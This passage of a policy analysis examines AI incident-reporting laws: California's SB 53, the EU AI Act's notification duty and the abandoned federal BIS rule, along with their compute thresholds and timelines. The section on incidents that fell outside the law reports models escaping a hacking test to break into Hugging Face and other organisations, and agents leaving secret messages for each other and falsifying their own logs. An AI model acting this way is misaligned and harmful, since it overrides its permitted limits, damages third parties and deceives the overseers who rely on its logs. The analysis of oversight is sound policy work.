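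The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection returned to the subject on October 27, at a hearing listed as *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*. The next day, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reported that lawmakers had questioned company executives and experts at a committee hearing. No official count of filings is known to have followed.

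Cal OES must produce annual reports on incidents "beginning January 1, 2027", which sets no clear deadline for the first one. That report will go to the Legislature and the governor, and will combine the information so that readers can't identify companies. It only has to cover critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it could be nearly empty, and it doesn't have to include the number of internal-use summaries. The Department of Technology must complete its first review of the law's definitions by January 1, 2027.

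### The first documents and the first alleged breach

Companies could meet the law's public disclosure requirements quickly because many had already done much of the work. In SB 53's opening findings, legislators acknowledged that the major developers had voluntarily made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but said that not all of them disclosed enough. Anthropic published a framework written for the new law in December 2025. For large developers that already had a framework online, the main change when the law took effect on January 1, 2026, was that the attorney general could take them to court for violating their own framework.

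The first known allegation came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on February 10 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The framework required safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that the model had reached the "high risk" level but that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it. OpenAI disputed the allegation.

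The published documents allowed an outside group with no access to OpenAI's systems to compare the company's promise with its description of a product and make a specific accusation in public. But whether such an accusation succeeds in court depends on how a judge interprets a document that the company wrote and can rewrite, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. As of early December 2026, the attorney general was not known to have sued any developer under SB 53.

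The record on the five milestones is as follows:

| Milestone | Date for SB 53 | Days after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | September 29, 2025 | 0 |
| Applying | January 1, 2026 | 94 |
| Channel open | By August 10, 2026; opening date not public | 315 at most |
| Reports received | Published frameworks by January 1, 2026; no official date for filings with Cal OES | 94 for published documents; unknown for filings |
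| Enforceable | January 1, 2026, for large frontier developers | 94 |

### Incidents that fell outside the law

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face that began when models escaped from a test of their hacking ability, apparently to find the answers. At least one of the models was unreleased. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI to an earlier incident in May involving a German website.

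Snow told the August hearing that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold and that the state had learned of the recent incidents through voluntary public disclosure. Under the statute, an event is a critical safety incident only if it fits one of these descriptions:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
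- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth description could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena considered each of its conditions. They found deception arguable, because the models had bypassed restrictions and used stolen information, but the public didn't yet know whether the models had tried to hide this. They thought the exception for evaluations probably didn't help OpenAI, since it had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled setting, not to elicit deception. The last condition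 seemed the hardest to meet, because the break-in did far less harm than a disaster that killed 50 people.

Arnold and Llerena's reading of the exception fits its wording better than KQED's statement that the law expressly excluded the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exception covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which refers to deceiving the developer, but OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack.

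Later evidence strengthened the case for deception. At the end of August, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation for which OpenAI had given them limited access. Mission Local's summary describes AI agents that left secret messages for each other and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log is an attempt to mislead whoever monitors it. Cal OES took its position before the investigation came out and isn't known to have revised it.

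The remaining question is whether the incident increased catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition of such a risk includes a model escaping its developer's control and a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Both happened, though not at the scale the definition requires. A company can reasonably argue that a small break-in doesn't make a catastrophe materially more likely, and a regulator can reasonably answer that it shows the safeguards against one have failed. But the company first decides whether to report the incident, and if it decides not to, the regulator may never hear of it.

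Some official descriptions of the law left out deception, the category of incident that might have covered the break-in. The background paper for the August hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. A legislator who relied on it would have thought the law clearly didn't cover the break-in, when that was uncertain.

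Even if an incident had been reportable, the state would have learned little from the report. SB 53 requires the report to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful than anything the state would receive under the law.

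### Whether the narrow definition was a mistake

Wiener's view changed over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that the work wasn't finished. In September he told Mission Local that the people who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction had been wrong, and that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in vindicating the vetoed bill.

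His claim is plausible but not certain. SB 1047 would have made developers report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a model acting on its own without a user's request could have qualified. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument as under SB 53. The audits are a clearer difference, because SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026, so an outside auditor might have examined OpenAI's test procedures before July. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. For reporting alone, the veto caused a one-year delay, because SB 1047's duties would have begun in January 2025.

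State officials defended the narrower law. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is fair, since large companies deal with security problems constantly and a small office that received hundreds of minor reports could miss an important one. The governor's office added that SB 53 was designed to change as threats changed.

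The first argument doesn't justify leaving out the events of 2026. OpenAI's models had attacked another company without human direction, which is far more serious than a stolen laptop. Snow himself described the attack as different from the cyber threats he usually presented to legislators. A report takes a few sentences, so a developer would lose very little by filing one that turned out to be unimportant. Arnold and Llerena also argue that nobody can decide whether an incident qualifies without already knowing whether the model deceived its developer and whether the risk has increased. Officials need a report before they can find that out.

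Voluntary disclosure worked in this case, but partly by luck. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, five days before OpenAI publicly linked its models to the attack. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, testified that the company found its own three cases only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to review about 141,000 test logs. A broader definition alone would not have revealed those cases, because SB 53's 15-day deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, and a developer that doesn't check its logs may never discover one.

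SB 53 is less adaptable than claimed. The Department of Technology has to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. Cal OES can adopt regulations that recognize equivalent federal rules, but that power wouldn't let it add new kinds of incident. To widen the definition, the Legislature has to pass another law.

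### The state's proposals for a stronger law

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked for a stronger law in August, weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure and after saying that a forthcoming model had reached the company's own "critical" level for hacking ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor their models for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past an outside organization's security and expose its confidential information. It would also require cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

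The monitoring requirement would help with incidents that a developer hasn't noticed. The proposed category is still fairly narrow, since it might not cover a model taking over an outsider's computers without exposing confidential information.

In early September Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Two weeks later Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order called for expert advice on updating the state's safety laws and on how companies or the state could shut down a dangerous model. It also told agencies to speed up two newly signed laws,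 one creating a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models and the other a state registry of AI auditors.

The state published its recommendations on November 18, 120 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists these among the proposals:

- The state would set baseline safety standards that all AI companies must meet, instead of letting each company write its own.
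- Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- More kinds of safety incident would be reportable.
- Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input.

The second proposal could close the gap SB 53 left by not requiring notice when training starts. An independent tester can't examine a model during training without knowing that training is under way, so the company would have to notify the tester. The announcement doesn't list a duty to notify the state, and legislators would have to decide whether testers should pass the information on.

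Most of these recommendations need legislation. An ordinary California law signed in the fall of 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, about a year and a half after the Hugging Face incident. Legislators could act sooner with an urgency measure, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Until the law changes, the existing definition of an incident remains in force. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI case, which could produce far more information than the four items on Cal OES's form.

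### New York and Illinois

Two other states have enacted similar laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Like SB 53, both cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its requirements take effect on January 1, 2027, a year after California's. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

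A shorter deadline makes no difference if the incident isn't reportable. Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so a developer that decided the Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53 could reach the same conclusion about the New York and Illinois laws.

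## Which training runs the thresholds caught, and how early

A reporting requirement can be in force and still produce no reports if nobody trains a large enough model. No government publishes a count of the models above its threshold. The best substitute comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates the training compute of publicly announced models. By its estimates, no released model exceeded the federal threshold of 10^26 operations while Biden's executive order was in force, but more than 30 exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 before anyone had to notify the AI Office.

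### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

When a developer publishes a model's parameter count and training tokens, Epoch estimates compute by multiplying them in the standard formula. If it knows only the chips and the length of the run, it estimates from those. Most leading developers publish neither, so Epoch often estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that matches the new model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch doesn't use this method for reasoning models, because they use extra computation while answering and so may score higher than their training alone would explain.

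Epoch AI tested the method by withholding one model's known compute at a time and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which could misclassify a model near a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

Each entry in the database has a confidence label. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, gives 90% intervals of a factor of three either way for "confident" entries, ten for "likely" ones and about 30 for "speculative" ones. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP labels its figure for ByteDance's Doubao-pro high-precision, but another Epoch table, *Compute-intensive models*, labels the same figure speculative.

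### How many models were above each threshold

Below, the counts up to January 2025 use the release dates and numerical estimates in *Compute-intensive models*. They leave out a few models, such as OpenAI's video generator Sora, that Epoch believes crossed 10^25 but for which it has no figure.

| Date | Event | Known models above 10^25 | Known models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden's order set 10^26 | 1 | 0 |
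| December 9, 2023 | EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 | 4 | 0 |
| January 26, 2024 | BIS issued its survey | 5 | 0 |
| September 9, 2024 | BIS proposed its quarterly rule | 17 | 0 |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revoked the order | 18 | 0 |
| August 2, 2025 | EU notification duty began | More than 30 | At least 2 |
| September 29, 2025 | California adopted 10^26 | More than 30 | At least 2 |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53's duties began | No reliable count | About 10, as projected in May 2025 |
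| Early December 2026 | Latest position | No reliable count | About 30 by the start of 2027, as projected in May 2025 |

The single model in the first row is GPT-4. Epoch estimates that its training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so there may have been no models above the EU's future threshold in October 2023.

More than 30 models had passed the threshold by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Developers had announced about two such models a month during 2024. Epoch's full list from that period has 33 models, and it rated its training compute estimates as high-precision for nine of them, low-precision for 14 and speculative for ten. Epoch also named 22 models that were probably below the threshold but that it couldn't rule out, which would bring the total to 55 if all of them were above it. The total could also be under 30,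 since many of the estimates rest on benchmark scores.

Two of the 33 models are listed at exactly 10^25 FLOP, but the EU's presumption applies only above that figure. Inflection AI reported about 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2. The available evidence for Inflection-2.5 pointed to 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch raised the figure to 10^25 because the model outperformed its predecessor. The list also covers the whole world, including a model that Saudi Aramco built from its own company records and may never have offered in Europe. It therefore indicates how many models the threshold could reach, but the number of notices due to the AI Office was probably smaller.

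The two clear cases above 10^26 in 2025 were xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, and Grok 4, which Epoch AI put at about 5 × 10^26 and called the largest known training run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may be a third. Epoch speculatively estimates it at 1.5 × 10^26, but with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

There is no reliable count for late 2026 of the training runs the thresholds caught. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found that almost none of the past year's leading models had even a rough compute estimate, and that no developer had reported a figure for any model on the timeline of leading systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, had already listed training compute among the subjects on which companies were most opaque, and the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in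 a year.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios). The AI Office should be able to improve on these forecasts, because every notice it receives has to include an estimate of the model's compute. It may now be the only body outside the industry that could produce an actual count.

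### Large training runs while Biden's order stood

When BIS sent its survey in January 2024, the largest known model was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or half the 10^26 threshold. Unless a developer was keeping a much larger model secret, there was no finished model above the threshold for the government to learn about. It could still learn about plans, security practices and, if BIS asked the right companies, computing clusters. The red-team results that the White House later mentioned presumably came from unfinished models or models below the threshold.

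It was worth asking developers about their training plans. In April 2024, Rahman, Owen and You calculated in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that the biggest models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if training compute kept growing fourfold annually. Judged by release dates, their forecast was slightly early. xAI didn't release Grok-3 until February 17, 2025, 476 days after Biden signed the order and 28 days after Trump revoked it.

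Judged by training dates, they were almost certainly right. Epoch AI uses 100 days as a typical length for the largest runs, citing Grok-3 and GPT-4. Suppose xAI trained Grok-3 at a steady pace for 100 days and finished on the day of release, which is the latest possible date. Training then began on November 9, 2024, and the total passed 10^26 after

100 × (10^26 ÷ 4.64 × 10^26) ≈ 22 days,

or around December 1. If Epoch's estimate is three times too high, the limit of its margin for this entry, a steady run would still have crossed the line by about January 13.

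At least one American company, xAI, probably trained a model above the threshold while the president's order still called for continuing reports. BIS had no way to collect those reports, because its survey had gone out about ten months before the run and its rule was still a draft. Unless xAI received the survey and described the planned run in its answers, BIS had no legal right to be told about it.

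GPT-4.5's training may have been another such run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of peak speed, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the high ends give 5.6 × 10^26. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 operations has a lower estimate of 6.4 × 10^25, based on the model's benchmark scores. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, so the run must have been under way by the end of November 2024, well before the revocation. Nobody outside the company can say with confidence whether the run was reportable, which a notice to BIS would have settled.

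The order's cluster threshold was also ambiguous, because it didn't specify a numerical precision. xAI trained Grok-3, the first known model to use more than 10^26 operations, on about 100,000 H100s. At 16-bit precision, their combined peak is 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second, about 1% below the threshold of 10^20. At 8-bit precision, it is nearly double the threshold. xAI could therefore have argued that the cluster wasn't reportable.

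### One training run under each requirement

Suppose a large American developer decides on April 20 to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and sell it in Europe and California. Training starts on May 1 and ends on June 30, and the model goes on sale on September 15. At a steady pace, the number of operations passes 10^25 on May 5 and 10^26 on June 10. Suppose also that every requirement is in force that year, including the BIS rule, which never actually took effect.

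| Requirement | First required word of the run | Stage of the run |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification | AI Office, by May 4 | Fourth day of training |
| Proposed federal rule | BIS, by July 15 | 15 days after training ended |
| California's SB 53 | The public, by September 15 | Day of deployment, 77 days after training ended |
| One-off federal survey | None, if the company had answered before April 20 | Never |
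| Federal voluntary scheme of 2026 | None | Perhaps some weeks before release, if the company takes part |

The EU date depends on the Commission being right that a company "knows" its model will cross the threshold once it approves the plan. A company that rejected this reading would still have to notify the AI Office within two weeks of passing 10^25, so by May 19. Either way, the office would learn of the run before most of the training is done. The EU's lower threshold helps, because a run this large passes 10^25 in its first week.

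Under the BIS proposal, the company's April notice was due on April 15, five days before it made the decision, and its next notice isn't due until July 15. Had the company decided a week earlier, on April 13, BIS would have known by April 15, more than two weeks before training began.

If decisions are spread evenly over the quarter, BIS would learn of about 22% of runs like the one in the example only after they had finished. The developer takes 71 days from decision to final step, and the deadlines are about 91 days apart, so the run ends before the next deadline only if the decision falls in the first 20 days after the previous one. This can't happen to a run that takes more than 92 days from decision to finish, because a deadline always falls before it ends.

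The biggest runs are usually longer than that, and Epoch AI found that frontier training runs had been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year. But clusters are growing too, so runs only modestly above the threshold are more likely to finish before they are reported. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the capacity of the largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 1.5 million H100s. If its owner used all of that for a single run at 40% of peak speed, the run would pass 10^26 operations in 47 hours. A quarterly reporting schedule drawn up in 2024 would work poorly for a run that short, but the EU's two-week limit would still produce a notice soon after it ended.

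In California, Cal OES might learn of the model before September from a confidential summary of risks from internal use. But if the company made its assessment in July and reported by calendar quarter, the summary would arrive around October 1, after the model was on sale. Since a transparency report doesn't have to state training compute, the state might never learn that this run exceeded 10^26.

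### Whether thresholds age faster than laws start

A threshold fixes one number while the cost of reaching it and the ability it buys both change. Laws are slow enough for this to matter. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, and the duty to notify began 602 days later. If the long-run trends that Epoch AI reports held over that period, this is what changed in the meantime:

- AI chips delivered almost twice as much performance per dollar, so the hardware cost of reaching 10^25 fell by nearly half.
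- Training compute for the leading language models, which has grown fivefold a year since 2020, rose about 14-fold.

Better algorithms also let developers train more capable models without reaching the threshold. Epoch AI puts published estimates of the gain in training efficiency between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year. At those rates, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP to reach in December 2023 would have taken between 6 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP by August 2025. A model as capable as those negotiators had in mind could therefore have been well below the threshold on the day the duty began.

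As a compute threshold ages, it catches more models that are no longer among the most advanced and misses some capable ones. Raising the threshold excludes more of the less advanced models but also misses more capable ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

The overcrowding is real, but its effect on a reporting duty is easy to exaggerate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A small office could read 306 short notices but could not evaluate 306 models. In Europe, crossing the threshold also brings duties to assess and reduce risk, which the AI Office has to supervise, and the case for raising the EU threshold rests on those duties. In Washington in 2024, the problem was too few filers, since BIS had estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have anything to file.

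Models that stay below a reporting threshold are the more serious worry, and GPT-5 is the best-known example of how that can happen. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change of method. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. Then they learned to train models to reason, which let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million afterward could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million afterward. Epoch stresses that the tenfold figure is rough and varies by benchmark.

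The EU and California thresholds both count reinforcement learning compute, so a developer can't escape them simply by moving compute there from pre-training. But the total can still fall. A model that would once have needed 1.5 × 10^26 operations might need something like 1.5 × 10^25, which is enough to require notifying the EU but far too little to trigger any duty in California. None of the thresholds counts the compute a model uses to answer customers, which can also improve its performance. When a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, the EU's total also omits the compute that trained the larger model.

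The final training run also shows less and less of what a company is doing. Epoch AI found that the final run used a minority of research and development compute at all three companies where it could make the comparison, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments and other work that no threshold covers.

Epoch AI regarded GPT-5 as an exception to the trend of rising training compute. It argued that compute for reasoning training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total, and developers would then have to increase total compute again to keep improving their models. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. If so, the most capable models will remain far above both thresholds, and the models below them will mostly be a generation behind. The forecast is plausible, but outsiders can't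 check it without published compute figures for recent models.

### How governments have updated their thresholds

Supporters of compute thresholds also point out that a government can change them. One option is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. In Epoch's median projection, only 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run, while the total number above 10^26 exceeds 200. A relative threshold would keep an authority focused on the leading developers. But to apply it, a developer would need to know how much compute its rivals used, which they no longer publish. An authority would have to collect the figures in confidence and announce a new threshold every year.

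No government has done this, and none has yet changed the compute threshold for a general-purpose model.

Biden's order required Commerce to define its own thresholds and keep them up to date. BIS kept 10^26 for models in its draft rule, so the order's temporary figure was still the only one in use when Trump revoked it. The federal scheme of 2026 avoids the problem of outdated compute thresholds by testing models' cyber capabilities instead. Officials can revise that test without changing a law, but it is classified, so outsiders can't judge whether it is up to date.

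The Commission has the most flexible powers. It can exempt individual models above the 10^25 threshold and designate others below it, which addresses both of the problems that arise as a threshold ages. Changing the number can't address both. There was no public sign by early December 2026 that the Commission had changed the threshold, and there is no known case of a designation.

California needs a new law to change its threshold, because the Department of Technology can only recommend a different one. Unless legislators pass an urgency measure, the 10^26 threshold will stay in place for at least 27 months after the state adopted it.

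## What slowed reporting, and which delays were avoidable

The federal survey became binding on companies 88 days after Biden's order of October 30, 2023, and the EU's notification duty became binding 602 days after the political agreement of December 9, 2023. The federal rule never became binding. The table counts from the same dates for the federal and EU measures, and from Newsom's signature on September 29, 2025, for California.

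| Milestone | Federal survey | Federal rule | EU notification | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 88 | Never; BIS published a draft on day 317, and Trump revoked the order 131 days later | 164 | 0 |
| Applying | 88 | Never | 602; 1,332 for models already on the market | 94 |
| Channel open | 88, if the survey included instructions for replying | Never | Unknown | Unknown; 315 at most |
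| Reports received | Unknown; 315 at most | Never | Unknown; probably between 602 and about 965 | 94 for published documents; unknown for filings with the state |
| Enforceable | Unknown | Never | 967, except for models already on the market | 94, for large developers |

The starting points aren't equivalent. A president can sign an order without a vote, whereas EU negotiators had argued over the AI Act for more than two and a half years before they agreed. California's SB 53 looks fastest partly because the count leaves out the Legislature's work. Its duties took effect 176 days after Senator Wiener turned the bill into a disclosure measure on July 9, 2025, which is still less than a third of the EU's time.

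### Where the days went

Each total breaks down into shorter stretches with different causes:

| Stretch | Days | What filled it | Required, chosen or accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal: order to survey | 88 | Writing questions and picking recipients | Chosen; the order allowed 90 |
| Federal: survey to published draft | 229 | Drafting and White House review | Mostly chosen, as far as is known |
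| Federal: comment period | 30 | Public comments | Required |
| Federal: end of comments to revocation | 101 | Work on a final rule, until the government changed | Partly required; BIS didn't control the end date |
| EU: agreement to final vote | 164 | Legal checks and formal votes | Mostly required |
| EU: final vote to entry into force | 72 | Signature, publication and a 20-day wait | Mostly required |
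| EU: entry into force to application | 366 | Preparation time | Chosen |
| EU: application to penalties | 365 | More preparation time | Chosen |
| California: signature to effect | 94 | The usual wait for a new state law | Default; a two-thirds vote could have removed it |

A lack of legal authority delayed reporting in the EU and California, since neither could demand a report until lawmakers had passed an act. In the EU this accounts for 236 of the 967 days, and officials could have saved only a few of them. A lack of authority does not explain either federal delay, because Section 705 of the Defense Production Act gave BIS the same power to collect information by survey as by regulation.

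Rulemaking procedure could have slowed only the federal rule, and BIS faced fewer procedural requirements than most agencies do. Section 709 of the Defense Production Act, codified as *Public participation in rulemaking*, exempts regulations made under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules. BIS still had to publish its text, accept comments for at least 30 days (it allowed exactly 30), consider all of them, and publish written responses with the final version.

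The longest federal gap came earlier, in the 229 days between the survey and the published draft. No law made BIS wait, although White House officials had to review the text. BIS has never explained the gap. It may have wanted to learn from the survey, which it later called a pilot, or to see NIST's guidance on red-teaming, due in late July 2024. Neither was a strong reason to wait, because the draft left the detailed questions to instructions BIS would send later. BIS could have published the thresholds and the reporting calendar in the spring and refined its questions over the summer.

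Politics ended the federal rule and delayed California's by a year, the time between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53. The California delay was avoidable, since Newsom chose to veto the first bill. BIS could not control the 2024 election, but it took an obvious risk by publishing its draft two months beforehand, when Republicans had already promised in their July platform to repeal Biden's order. Political opposition does little to explain the EU's dates, because France, Germany and Italy fought the binding rules before the count begins. They may have won longer deadlines in return for their consent, but there is no public evidence that they did.

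EU lawmakers chose to give companies 731 of the 967 days, about three-quarters, to prepare. Companies needed some of that time to build safety programs but hardly any to write a notice. California's 94 days came from the state's calendar, under which most laws signed in the fall take effect on January 1, rather than from a decision to give companies time to prepare. The federal draft had no grace period apart from the wait for the next quarterly date.

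Delay caused by limited administrative capacity is harder to separate from delay meant to give developers time to prepare, because the EU's year without penalties helped the regulator too. The European Commission states that the AI Office used the run-up to August 2026 to set up the "structures and competencies" it needed for enforcement. But a staff shortage doesn't explain why the duty to send a short notice could not start before August 2025.

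In California, limited capacity delayed the use of the law but not its legal start. In November 2026, 407 days after the signing, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* still described implementation as just beginning. The choices it listed for the state included which companies such policies should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents.

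Any account of BIS's capacity is mostly guesswork. BIS issued the far more complicated AI diffusion rule in January 2025, so it could finish a large regulation under pressure. That suggests it gave the reporting rule a lower priority. But the reporting rule came from the office that studies the defense industry, and the specialists who wrote export controls may not have been free to help or suited to the work.

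### Whether BIS could have finished its rule before January 2025

When comments closed on October 11, 2024, BIS had 101 days left under Biden. It still had to do the following:

1. Read the comments and decide what to change.
2. Write a response to them, as section 709 required.
3. Send the final text to the White House for review, for which Executive Order 12866 normally allows up to 90 days.
4. Submit the rule to Congress and publish it.

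BIS didn't need a new paperwork clearance, because it planned to use its existing one. It also didn't have to wait the 30 days that the Administrative Procedure Act usually requires between publishing a rule and putting it into effect. So a final rule was possible by early January if the reviewers worked quickly and BIS made few changes to the proposal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) record suggests it would have taken longer. *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), another BIS rule under the Defense Production Act, covers the system that puts defense orders ahead of civilian ones. BIS received one comment on its first proposal, and that comment and its own deliberations led it to write a second, published on January 31, 2014. BIS received no comments on the second proposal and made no substantive changes to it, but the final rule still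 took until August 14, 195 days later.

At that pace, the AI reporting rule would have been final on March 25, 2025, two months after the revocation. This is weak evidence of how long the rule would have taken, because it comes from one slow case and nobody was in a hurry in 2014. The case does show that a comment can make a second proposal necessary. The Future of Life Institute had asked for raw red-teaming data and a registry of chips, and BIS would probably have needed another proposal if it had accepted changes that large.

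Even a very fast final rule would have produced almost no information before Trump took office. If BIS had published the rule on January 6, 2025, the first notices would have been due on January 15. If BIS had emailed its questions the next day, companies would have had until February 15 to answer, 26 days after the revocation. For answers to be due by January 19, BIS would have had to send its questions by December 20. The last quarterly notices before then would have been due on October 15, four days after the comment period closed. So unless BIS had added a special first deadline, no detailed answer could realistically have been due while Biden was president.

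BIS could have finalized the rule before the revocation if it had published its draft in early 2024. Had it published by March 26, two months after the survey, and then taken 195 days to finalize it, as in 2014, the rule would have been final by October 7. Companies would have sent their first notices on October 15 and answered BIS's questions in November or December. The government would have completed one round of reporting and received the notices for a second just before the revocation.

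BIS also had two faster routes. The simpler was to repeat the survey. BIS already had the questions and a list of recipients, so a second round should have taken much less than 88 days to prepare. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI probably passed 10^26 operations around the beginning of December 2024, and an October survey could have asked about the run while it was still a plan. Repeated surveys would have missed companies that weren't on the list. A company could have argued that sending identical questions every quarter amounted to a regulation issued without public comment. That risk seems worth taking for two or three rounds, since each survey would have resembled the industry studies BIS had carried out for decades.

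BIS could instead have issued a temporary rule. Under section 709, an official may skip the comment period after finding that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make it impracticable, provided the rule is temporary and BIS publishes its reasons. The official must still allow 30 days for comments before any permanent version. A temporary rule would have created a standing reporting duty by early 2024, but the finding would have been hard to defend. BIS later said the threshold exceeded the compute used for all or nearly all existing models, and the only deadline was one the president had set. The diffusion rule isn't a good precedent, because BIS issued it under export control law.

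### Whether a finished rule would have survived

Revoking Biden's order would not by itself have canceled a final reporting rule. The draft in the Federal Register cited three sources of authority: the Defense Production Act, President Obama's order delegating powers under it, and Biden's order. The first two would have remained. To repeal the rule properly, BIS would have had to publish a notice and take comments again for at least 30 days.

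The new administration could have ignored a reporting rule. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS's new head, Jeffrey Kessler, told staff not to enforce the diffusion rule, and the bureau promised a formal notice later. GAO found that Commerce still hadn't rescinded it a year later. A reporting rule would have faced less opposition, since it would have cost the industry perhaps $1 million a year and blocked no sales. But it was meant to carry out an order that Trump had promised to repeal, and a similar instruction to staff could have stopped BIS from sending any questions.

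A dormant rule would still have had some value, because a later president could have revived it without starting over. But under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can strike down rules that agencies completed in the last months of the old one, with simple majorities in both houses and the president's signature. The agency then can't issue a substantially similar rule unless a later law allows it. Republicans controlled both houses from January 2025, so a reporting rule finished that month could have left future administrations with less freedom than the abandoned draft did.

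### The argument that three months is enough

The 88-day survey invites an obvious argument that any government could set up reporting in about three months. It has four premises:

1. The government already has the legal power to demand the information.
2. The companies that must answer are few, and officials know who they are.
3. The questions are simple enough to write and answer quickly.
4. Companies comply.

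The premise about legal power was true of the United States in 2023 but not of the EU or California, which had to legislate. It was still true of the United States on December 5, 2026, but section 705 of the Defense Production Act was due to expire six days later. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and the Congressional Research Service doesn't list section 705 among the few exempt provisions. The text of the *AGOA Extension Act* (2026) in the Congressional Record shows that a stopgap spending law moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The president signed that law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

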